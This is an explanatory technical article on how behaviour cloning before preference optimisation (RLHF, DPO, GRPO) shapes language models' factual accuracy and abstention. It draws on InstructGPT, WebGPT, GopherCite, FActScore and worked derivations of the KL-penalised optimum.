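# Behaviour cloning on expert answers before preference optimisation: effects on factual reliability

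## Imitation, preference optimisation and how factual reliability is measured

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, based on the text before it. Developers first train one on a very large body of writing. The resulting base model continues documents fluently but does not dependably answer questions, so developers train it further, commonly in two stages. In the first, behaviour cloning, they collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. Most papers on language models call this supervised fine-tuning. In the second, preference optimisation, they train the model on judgements of which answer to a prompt is better. The first stage is called a warm start when it is short and serves mainly to give the second a usable model to begin from.

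In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the best-known version of this pipeline to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They first trained the model to imitate answers that people had written for about 13,000 prompts, and then used human rankings of model outputs for about 33,000 prompts.

A factually reliable model makes mostly true claims and abstains (declines to answer, or says that it does not know) when it lacks the knowledge. Training on expert answers can affect both behaviours. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) points out that an answer to a factual question teaches a model how to respond and also requires it to produce particular facts. A model can learn to respond the way an expert does without having the facts.

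### Cloning an expert's answer

*K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024) describes a physician's answer to a question about which medicine doctors usually choose for a patient with diabetes and high blood pressure. The physician recommends an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, two families of blood-pressure drug, alone or with certain other medicines, but never an ACE inhibitor and an ARB together.

To clone that answer, a developer first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Write $x$ for the question and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the expert's answer. The model is a policy $\pi_\theta$, a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. It produces text one token at a time, so the probability of the whole answer is a product of token probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum. The cloning loss is the negative of that sum, averaged over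 the set $\mathcal{D}$ of questions and expert answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} -\big(\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_T\big), \qquad p_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens of the expert's answer before position $t$, and $p_t$ is the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's next token given those tokens. Robotics and planning use the same method in a more general form. *LM-GRASP* (2026) defines behaviour cloning as maximising the log-probability of an expert's action in each state. For a language model, the state is the question plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token.

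The loss is about 0.11 when the policy already gives the expert's next token a probability of 0.9, and about 3.9 when it gives the token a probability of 0.02. Training therefore pushes hardest on the expert tokens to which the policy gave the lowest probability. In the blood-pressure answer, the connecting phrases add almost nothing to the loss, which comes mainly from the drug names and the warning if the policy would not have produced them itself.

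The loss depends on the probability the model gives each token the expert wrote, not on whether the model knows the fact behind it. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) rewrites the loss as a comparison with a target that gives probability one to the expert's token and zero to every other token. A harmless synonym therefore has the same target of zero as a word that reverses the medical advice. Two base models might each give the token "ARB" a probability of 0.02, one because it learned about hypertension in pretraining and would have written "angiotensin receptor blocker" instead, the other because it lacks the relevant knowledge. The loss at that token is identical for both, even though the recommendation is a known fact for the first model and an unknown fact for the second. A fact is known if the base model can produce it when questioned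 repeatedly before fine-tuning.

Cloning also learns only from good examples. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, observe that it offers no direct way to make fluent but false answers less likely. Because probabilities sum to one, making the expert's answer more likely lowers the combined probability of all other answers, but it doesn't target the false ones. Some of the others may be good, since an expert's text shows only one way to solve a problem. *RASFT* (2026) makes this point about worked solutions in reasoning tasks.

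### Who the expert is

The formula is the same whoever or whatever wrote $y$. In imitation learning, the "expert" is simply the source being imitated, whether or not it is qualified. In *LM-GRASP* the expert is a search procedure that puts jobs in a good order. In *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) it is another language model, whose answers are cloned with the loss above before reinforcement learning. Depending on their source, answers can carry a physician's knowledge or a model's gaps and errors, so evidence about one kind of imitation does not automatically hold for the other. The distinction is easy to lose because most cloning data now comes from models. In *Lecture 2* of his course on training with human feedback, Lambert describes synthetic answers as the dominant source and names healthcare and law as areas that still need human writers.

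Human writers are not always specialists either. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, whom they screened for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting harmful outputs. That screening is sensible for a general assistant, but passing it is little evidence that someone can treat hypertension.

K-QA is at the other extreme. Six physicians working for K Health, an online clinical service, wrote answers to 201 patient questions, and another physician reviewed them. The writers had unlimited time and access to references such as UpToDate and PubMed, but were told not to use generative models. The writing took about 400 hours and cost roughly $26,000, or about two hours and $130 per answer. Manes and colleagues built the set to test models rather than train them, but the cost may explain why training sets of this quality stay small.

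"Curated" is a looser word. It may mean that specialists chose the material while the answers came from trusted websites such as MedlinePlus or the Mayo Clinic, as in some of the health collections behind *MedHalu* (2024), a benchmark for detecting false medical statements. The phrase "expert-curated" therefore doesn't establish who wrote the answers, who checked them or whether they cite sources. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) required references so that judges could check an answer without researching the question themselves. When physicians look things up, their answers record the outcome of a search, but a model that clones the text without a search tool must produce the same facts from memory.

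Dataset descriptions are more likely to omit abstention than any other property. Manes and colleagues kept only questions that a doctor can answer without the patient's history, which makes it possible to score answers in a test. A training dataset selected this way would contain hardly any examples of an expert declining to give a verdict.

### From comparisons to a better policy

The cloned model is the starting policy for preference optimisation. If a developer asks it the blood-pressure question several times, it will produce different answers. Suppose one answer recommends an ACE inhibitor or an ARB and warns against combining them, while another, longer and more assured, recommends taking both. A judge compares the two and prefers the first. The preferred answer is denoted $y_w$ and the other $y_l$.

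The comparison reflects only what the judge noticed. A cardiologist would catch the dangerous advice, but someone without medical training might well choose the confident answer. Chaduvula and colleagues give an easier example, in which an annotator comparing answers to a question about Australia's capital may prefer a full sentence about Sydney to the single word "Canberra". Judges also disagree with one another. The labelers who supplied Ouyang and colleagues' training data agreed about 73% of the time.

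A reward model turns such choices into a score. Developers usually make it from the cloned model by replacing the output layer with one that gives a single number, $r(x,y)$. They then assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the chance that a judge prefers one answer depends on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

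Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the comparisons. To get more comparisons from each prompt, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and no particular score separates true answers from false ones. One answer in each pair is treated as preferred even when both are false.

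Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy towards answers with high scores, under a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the starting policy:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

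The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the new policy produces, it takes the logarithm of how many times as probable that answer is as it was under the reference, then averages the results. An answer that is now ten times as probable has its reward reduced by about $2.3\beta$, so the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly change is penalised. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

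Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model without further training. The system draws $n$ answers from the policy, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one. Nakano and colleagues tried 4, 16 and 64 answers. They called the method rejection sampling, but Lambert uses that name only for a different procedure, in which developers fine-tune the model on the winning answers. Because best-of-n leaves the parameters unchanged, the extra computation is repeated for every query. For the blood-pressure question, it helps only if one of the $n$ answers is correct and the reward model ranks that answer first.

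Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The KL-penalised objective has a closed-form solution, and Rafailov and colleagues used it to express the reward through the policy itself. Write $\Delta_\theta(y)$ for the change that training has made to an answer's log-probability: its value under the current policy minus its value under the reference policy. Substituting the new expression for the reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss on pairs of answers:

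$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

At the first step the policy equals the reference, so both log-probability changes are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69, whatever the answers contain. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training raises the log-probability of the correct blood-pressure answer by 2 and lowers that of the dangerous one by 5. The gap between the two changes is 7, and the loss on the pair falls to about 0.40. The loss would be the same if the correct answer's log-probability fell by 2 and the dangerous one's by 9. Because the loss depends only on the gap, it can fall even when the correct answer becomes less probable.

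The update gives more weight to pairs of answers that the policy still orders wrongly. Ideally, the answers being compared are sampled from the reference policy. When no cloned model is available to serve as the reference, Rafailov and colleagues train one by maximising the probability of the preferred answers, which is the cloning loss applied to different targets.

### Counting true claims

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, and a single verdict on the whole hides the mixture. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in their biographies were themselves a mix. They therefore split each answer into atomic facts, short statements that each convey one piece of information, and checked every statement against a chosen knowledge source $\mathcal{C}$, which for biographies was Wikipedia. With $\mathcal{A}_y$ for the list of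 atomic facts in an answer $y$, the score of the answer is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}_y}\mathbb{1}\,[a \text{ is supported by } \mathcal{C}]$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f$ over the prompts it answers. The related supported-claim rate is the number of supported claims across all answers divided by the total number of claims. The two measures are equal for a single answer, but over many answers the supported-claim rate gives more weight to long ones.

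"Supported" means that a checker found evidence for the claim in the source, so a supported claim can still be false. People checked the first biographies at a cost of $4 each, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic checker. Its best versions came within two percentage points of the human score for a model as a whole, but they were less reliable on individual claims.

The method assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, that all claims count equally and that the source does not contradict itself; *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates all three assumptions. They are harder to meet in medicine. For example, carelessly splitting "an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, but not both" produces two supported claims, that doctors recommend ACE inhibitors and that they recommend ARBs, but loses the warning against taking both. The K-QA physicians kept the sentence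 whole and marked it "Must Have", a label they gave to 892 of their 1,589 statements. They marked the rest "Nice to Have". Manes and colleagues then measured how many Must Have statements a model's answer contains and, separately, how many of the physicians' statements it contradicts. The second count misses invented claims about matters the physicians never mentioned, because such claims contradict none of their statements.

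An answer with a higher supported-claim rate is not necessarily more useful. In a hypothetical example, one answer to a question makes 10 claims, of which 9 are correct, and another makes 30, of which 18 are correct. The first has the higher rate, 90% against 60%, but the second is more informative, as measured by the number of correct claims. The second also contains 12 false claims, compared with one in the first, and a patient cannot tell which claims are false. The averaging method also affects the result, since the mean of the two rates is 75%, while the pooled rate (27 correct claims out of 40) is 67.5%.

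Min and colleagues found the same pattern in two real models, Alpaca and Vicuna, both trained on answers from other models rather than from experts. In the 7-billion-parameter versions, about 40% of each model's facts were supported, but Alpaca gave about 17 facts per biography and Vicuna about 46.

Abstention complicates the ranking further. Suppose model A answers ten questions and gets 9 of 10 claims correct in each answer, while model B answers only two of them, gets 18 of 30 claims correct in each, and declines the other eight.

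| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 10 | 2 |
| Correct claims | 90 | 36 |
| False claims | 10 | 24 |
| FActScore, abstentions left out | 90% | 60% |
| FActScore, abstentions counted as fully correct | 90% | 92% |
| FActScore, abstentions counted as zero | 90% | 12% |

Under the middle convention model B wins, even though it makes fewer correct claims and more false ones. Published work uses more than one of these conventions. Min and colleagues leave abstentions out, which gives ChatGPT 58.3%; counting its abstentions as failures would give 50.0%, and counting them as successes 64.2%. Becker and colleagues treat a refusal as fully supported. On 500 biographies, they report a FActScore of 79.3% for Qwen 3 Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, although only 60.5% of its claims were supported. The model had refused 243 times. They print the refusals and the number of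 supported claims next to the score, so readers can correct for this. Min and colleagues also recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of facts with any FActScore.

Accuracy on short questions, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, has the opposite bias. An abstention lowers accuracy as much as an error does, so guessing instead of abstaining can raise it but never lower it.

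A low abstention rate may mean that the model knows a lot, or that its training never included an example of declining. Min and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT's training lacked such examples. It answered 99.5% of their prompts and had the lowest score of the three systems that people checked by hand. To test whether a model declines the right questions, researchers need to know in advance which prompts are answerable. Becker and colleagues used a benchmark that pairs answerable prompts with unanswerable ones, many of them about things that do not exist, and counted how many of each kind the model refused.

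## Why imitation comes before preference optimisation

Preference optimisation needs pairs of answers in which one is better than the other, and a base model rarely produces them. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives the example of a base model that is given "What is the capital of France?" and continues with more quiz questions, because in its training text one quiz question usually follows another. A judge could rank two such continuations, but the ranking would not show which was more accurate about France's capital. After a round of imitation, the model answers the question, and judges can compare the claims in its answers. Ouyang and colleagues drew most of InstructGPT's comparisons from models that had already been trained by behaviour cloning.

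Judges also need factual answers in a form they can check, and a claim is much easier to assess beside the passage it rests on. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind question-answering model trained to write its claim, the title of a web page and a word-for-word quotation as a single string, with fixed markers between the parts. The imitation stage was meant to teach the model this syntax and give it a basic ability to answer with evidence.

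The cloned model is then reused in the second stage. Nakano et al. and Ouyang et al. both built their reward models from their cloned models, so the reward models had already been trained on the kind of answer they had to score. This is convenient but not necessary. GopherCite's reward model started from a 7-billion-parameter pretrained model that had not gone through the imitation stage, and choosing answers by its scores still improved them by a wide margin.

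Both OpenAI teams also used the cloned model as the reference policy for the KL penalty. In principle the choice matters, because using the base model as the reference would penalise the policy for every habit it had learned from cloning, including answering at all. Ouyang and colleagues got similar results when they used the original GPT-3 as the reference instead. But they were testing whether the penalty could restore performance that InstructGPT had lost on public benchmarks, and the policy still started from the cloned model, so the result doesn't show that training could have begun from GPT-3.

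Training should continue after cloning because the cloning loss measures resemblance to the demonstrator and does not directly optimise the quality of the answer. Nakano and colleagues thought cloning was unlikely to take a model far beyond human performance. A judge can prefer an answer that is better than any the demonstrators wrote.

Another reason to begin with imitation is that it takes less computation. For the largest InstructGPT model, behaviour cloning used about a twelfth as much computation as reinforcement learning. Verma points out that cloning gets a training signal from every token of an example, whereas reinforcement learning has to generate a whole answer before it gets a single score.

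### WebGPT

WebGPT (2021) shows how these reasons combine in factual question answering. Nakano and colleagues gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser to use in writing paragraph-length answers to questions from ELI5, a collection taken from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". At each step the model reads a written summary of the question, its past actions and the current page, then issues one command: search with Bing, follow a link, scroll, find text on the page, go back, quote a passage or stop. The system stores each quoted passage with its page's title and domain. When browsing ends, the model writes an answer from the question and the stored passages.

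GPT-3 could not have used this browser without training, because it did not know the format of a valid command. Nakano and colleagues therefore collected 6,209 demonstrations in which people answered questions with a graphical version of the same browser. Each demonstration took about 15 minutes. The work came from 56 contractors. Most had a university degree, and the five most active provided about half of all the data. They were generalists, so "expert" here means someone skilled at searching and summarising.

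WebGPT had access to the demonstrator's passages during training, so it could learn to copy the answer largely by using those sources instead of having to reproduce an expert's facts from memory. The argument that imitation teaches a model to guess is therefore much weaker here.

Judges then compared 21,548 pairs of model answers, spending about ten minutes on each pair. They rated how trustworthy the references were and marked how well each claim was supported, either by a reliable reference or by common knowledge. They were instructed to put unsupported information first among the criteria when making the final choice between the two answers. Training used only that final choice, on which two judges agreed 73% of the time. The reward model was trained on about 16,000 of the comparisons, and the rest were used for evaluation.

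With the 175-billion-parameter model, judges preferred the best of 64 cloned answers to a single cloned answer 68% of the time. They preferred the policy trained by reinforcement learning to the cloned model 58% of the time. Combining the two methods improved little on best-of-64 alone. Nakano and colleagues offer several explanations for these results. With 64 attempts, the system can visit many more websites and evaluate what it found afterwards. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from cloning and best-of-n, which may have made its errors easier to exploit through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also makes the policy's answers less varied, which leaves best-of-n less to choose from.

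Judges preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, with ties counted as half. Nakano and colleagues take this as a sign that the comparisons were essential, since a perfect copy of the demonstrators should score 50%. They concede that cloning alone might pass 50% if the model were more consistent than the people it imitates. On factual accuracy, which the judges rated separately, WebGPT did about as well as the demonstrators. The 56% therefore measures overall usefulness and is not evidence that preference optimisation made the model more accurate than the people it copied.

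Nakano and colleagues tested the cloned model on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, without best-of-n or reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 to extract a short answer from the cloned model's long one, and fine-tuned another in the same way but without the long answer. Accuracy was 69.5% with the long answer and 58.7% without it. Web access contributed to the gain, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of searching from that of the cloning that made searching possible.

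The final WebGPT system was less reliable on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. 75% of its answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. It beat GPT-3 on both measures but almost never abstained, whereas GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions when its prompt encouraged caution. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish will bring success, WebGPT quoted a page and answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

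### How much the demonstrations were worth

The 58% figure for reinforcement learning depends on how good the cloned model was. Nakano and colleagues first saw a larger gap, but they closed much of it just by tuning the number of passes over the demonstrations and the sampling temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. A comparison against a poorly tuned clone therefore overstates what preference optimisation adds.

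Judgements about quality, as well as imitation, shaped the starting policies in two projects before preference optimisation began. Nakano and colleagues chose the settings for their tuned baseline using human evaluations and the reward model's score. They kept training after the loss on held-out demonstrations had stopped falling, because the reward model's score usually kept rising. Ouyang and colleagues trained their cloned models for 16 passes over the data. The models began to overfit after one pass, but their reward model scores and human ratings continued to improve.

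More demonstrations would also have helped, but slowly. Each doubling raised the cloned policy's score by about 0.13 points on a separate reward model that Nakano and colleagues kept for validation. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a judge would prefer a policy with a 0.13-point lead about 53% of the time, since $\sigma(0.13) \approx 0.53$. The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many demonstrations imitation alone would need to match preference optimisation. A 58% preference corresponds to a lead of 0.32 points, or about two and a half doublings, which means some 35,000 demonstrations. A 68% preference corresponds to 0.75 points and nearly six doublings, or about 350,000 demonstrations. At 15 minutes each, the 350,000 demonstrations would take around 86,000 hours of work, against roughly 3,600 hours for all the comparisons. Both estimates assume that the trend continues well beyond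 the roughly 6,000 demonstrations used in the experiments.

### InstructGPT and GopherCite

Before InstructGPT was published in March 2022, OpenAI trained its earliest versions on demonstrations alone and offered them to customers through a web page called the Playground. These models produced the project's first answers, and most of the prompts for later training came from customers using them. Before they existed, few people sent GPT-3 anything phrased as an instruction, so Ouyang and colleagues had to ask their labelers to invent prompts. The reinforcement learning stage used about 31,000 customer prompts. Nobody wrote or ranked answers to these prompts, because the reward model did the scoring.

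Labelers liked the reinforcement-learning models' outputs best, then those of the cloned model, GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, and GPT-3 without one. The main factual result comes from tasks such as summarising, where the output should contain only information from the supplied text. InstructGPT made things up in 21% of those cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT was trained with both cloning and rankings, so these figures don't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

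Ouyang and colleagues suggest causes for some of InstructGPT's remaining faults. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model listed several theories about the benefits before saying that no scientific evidence supports them. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training set had too few prompts with false premises. The model also hedged on simple questions, and they suspect this was because they had told the judges to reward humility about what one knows.

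Menick and colleagues trained GopherCite without human demonstrations, which they considered standard but expensive. They showed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, a few examples of answers with quotations and had it generate tens of thousands more. Paid raters picked out answers that were plausible replies and supported by their quotations, and about 5,000 of these became the training set. They had also tried building training targets from the human annotations in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers marked in Wikipedia, but the resulting models were poor and their answers varied little. GopherCite was therefore first trained to imitate answers that Gopher had generated and raters had approved, rather than answers written by experts.

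It was also very short. Menick and colleagues stopped after 60 updates, slightly less than one pass over the data, because they wanted to keep the variety and general abilities of the original model. By then the model produced exact quotations about 75% of the time, even when the software did not force it to. Raters then judged how many of its answers were both plausible and supported:

| | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
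|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Imitation, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (16 for ELI5) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

The test sets had only 115 and 121 questions, so each figure has a margin of error of plus or minus six to eight points. The results are precise enough to show that picking the best of many answers helps, as in WebGPT, but not whether reinforcement learning improves on that method.

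The benefit of imitation alone is less clear. Gopher without fine-tuning scored 42.1% on ELI5, above the 36.4% for imitation, when the system sampled eight prompted answers and used text matching to find a quotation for each and to choose among them. The selection makes the comparison uneven, but the result suggests that imitation mainly taught the model to reliably produce answers with quotations. The large gains in quality came from the reward model.

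The reward model was also GopherCite's only way to abstain. Some of WebGPT's demonstrations showed the person avoiding the question, but Menick and colleagues trained their model always to answer. They then had the system reply "I don't know" whenever the reward model's score fell below a threshold. When it attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its Natural Questions answers and more than 80% of its ELI5 answers were plausible and supported. On TruthfulQA, however, GopherCite was no more truthful than before, because a quotation can support a false claim, for example when the page describes a fictional world.

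### Skipping the warm start

Many developers now start with a model that already follows instructions, which weakens the oldest reason for a separate imitation stage. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to reason at length before giving a long factual answer. In preliminary experiments, they tried leaving out the imitation stage.

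Without imitation first, the model trained with DPO struggled to keep to the required format of reasoning followed by a marked answer, and extra preference pairs about format did not fix this. Online reinforcement learning, in which the model is scored on answers it generates during training, produced the format even without imitation, but starting with imitation made training more stable and led to better answers. Chen and colleagues report no scores for the runs without imitation, so the size of the difference is unknown.

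The two loss functions may explain this. DPO's loss can fall without correctly formatted answers becoming more likely. The online method gives every malformed answer the model generates a score of −1, which directly discourages such answers.

For their reported runs, Chen and colleagues kept the warm start. They showed the model two handwritten examples, had it write ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions, and checked the claims in every answer against web searches. For each question, they trained the model on the answer with the highest share of supported claims. Because the model wrote these answers itself, without an expert, the training targets mostly contained facts it could already produce. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer better than the original model's.

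| | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | n/a |
| Imitation | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Imitation, then online reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Imitation raised the share of supported claims by about 11 percentage points but cut their number by a quarter. The model became more accurate partly because it made fewer claims. Either form of preference optimisation then raised the number of supported claims above its original level, but only the online form did so without making the answers less helpful, as rated by the judge.

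Its reward had two parts, the share of supported claims and a bonus when a judge model preferred the answer to the original model's. The bonus was meant to keep the model answering the question. In an early experiment, the model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It identified him as an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A run that rewarded only the share of supported claims reached 69.7% on that measure, but the judge preferred its answers only 43.5% of the time. These figures all come from automatic checkers, with no human validation.

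As a working rule, Verma suggests skipping the warm start if an instruction-tuned model already gives varied, well-formed attempts at the task, some right and some wrong. Otherwise, a few hundred to a few thousand good examples are often enough for the warm start. The mix of right and wrong attempts matters because group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the online method that both Verma and Chen and colleagues used, samples several answers to a prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, and training reinforces the two correct ones. If all four score 0, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

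Verma's search agent, a small model trained to look up answers, at first scored zero on every attempt because its malformed search queries failed the format check. After it imitated a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed, and reinforcement learning could then learn from the differences in score under the same reward. Verma recommends checking for this problem before training by sampling groups of answers and counting the groups in which every answer gets the same score.

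The rule comes from one practitioner's experience with rewards that a program can verify, such as a matching answer or a passed test, and it applies less well to human preferences. A reward model gives almost any two answers different scores, even when both are false. Groups of answers would therefore rarely tie, and Verma's check would pass a model that never states the correct fact. The rule also does not show that imitation is unnecessary, since an instruction-tuned model has usually already been through an imitation stage before its release.

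Other problems are also easy to mistake for the lack of a warm start. In one of Verma's runs, the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. An early chapter of the book attributes this to skipping the imitation stage, but a later one describes a task that was far too hard for the model. Starting with an easier task and gradually increasing the difficulty got the reward off zero.

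## How the starting policy limits what preference optimisation can reach

A run whose reward never leaves zero, like Verma's, is an extreme case of a wider problem. Preference optimisation mostly moves probability between answers the starting policy can already give. An answer that begins with very little probability is hard to reach because the KL penalty discourages large changes and online training learns only from answers the policy produces.

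### The best policy under the penalty

Take a single prompt $x$ and suppose that every possible answer has a known reward. Written as a sum over answers, the KL-penalised objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The probabilities must add up to one. The standard way to maximise under such a constraint, which *Learning When to Think* (2026) follows step by step, is to add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y\mid x)$ to zero:

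$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Rearranged, this says that the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ equals $r(x,y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials gives the solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

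The new probability of an answer is its reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, divided by a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Physicists call this form the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, with $\beta = 0.5$. The multipliers are then $e^{2} \approx 7.39$ for correct answers, $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ for wrong ones and 1 for abstentions. If the starting policy is also the reference, two different starts lead to very different results:

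| | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with some coverage | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Best policy from there | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Start with almost none | 0.001 | 0.989 | 0.010 |
| Best policy from there | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.07 |

In both cases the odds of a correct answer against a wrong one rise by the same factor, $e^4$, or about 55. They rise from 1:8 to nearly 7:1 for the better start, and from 1:989 to 1:18 for the poorer one. The model with the poorer start is still wrong almost nine times out of ten.

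The value of the objective tells the same story. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves the solution by rewriting the objective as

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

No policy can score above $\beta\log Z(x)$, because a KL divergence is never negative, and this limit depends on the reference policy through $Z(x)$. The score can rise from −0.70 to −0.03 with the better starting policy, but only from −0.99 to −0.94 with the poorer one.

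The same arithmetic applies to abstentions. Suppose the model almost never gives the correct answer, as in the poorer start, but declines half the time, so that the probabilities of a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer are 0.001, 0.500 and 0.499. The best policy then abstains 87% of the time and is wrong 12% of the time. When a starting policy almost never produces the correct answer, its most useful property is a high probability of declining. That probability may start out tiny if the experts' answers contained no abstentions.

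A smaller $\beta$ loosens the limit. When $\beta$ is below about 0.29, the correct answer becomes more likely than the wrong one even from a starting probability of 0.001. But a smaller $\beta$ also magnifies mistakes in the reward. If a reward model scores a fluent falsehood one point above the truth, training multiplies the odds in favour of the falsehood by about 7 at $\beta = 0.5$ and by about 150 at $\beta = 0.2$.

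### What sampling can find

Developers who train on mathematics or code can check answers with a program, so they often set the penalty close to zero or drop it. The formula then allows almost any answer with a non-zero starting probability to become the most likely one. In practice, the policy still has to produce that answer during training before the answer can be rewarded, and the probability that it does is called policy coverage.

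If a policy gives a correct answer with probability $p$, then $n$ independent samples contain at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. With 64 samples, this probability is 96% at $p = 5\%$ but 6% at $p = 0.1\%$, where an even chance takes about 690 samples. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves more generally that best-of-n sampling guarantees a good result with enough samples if the model covers the good answers, and that the number needed grows as those answers become rarer.

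Online training usually draws far fewer than 64 samples per prompt. With eight, the two policies above would produce a correct answer in 34% and 0.8% of groups. GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal, because it weights each sample in the update by its advantage, the reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j, \qquad \text{update} \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

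Moving the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ makes answer $y_i$ more probable. If all eight answers are wrong, each has a reward of −1 and an advantage of zero, so the policy does not change. If one of the eight is correct, the average reward is −0.75, so the correct answer has an advantage of 1.75 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25. If one is an abstention and the other seven are wrong, the abstention has an advantage of 0.875. A group with no correct answers can therefore still train the model to abstain, if the model already abstains sometimes.

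Many versions of the method also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This enlarges small differences, but the advantages stay at zero when all the rewards in a group are equal. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gives the expected variance within a group of size $g$ as $p(1-p)(g-1)/g$, where each reward is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. For groups of eight, the variance is 0.042 at $p = 5\%$ and 0.0009 at $p = 0.1\%$, nearly fifty times smaller.

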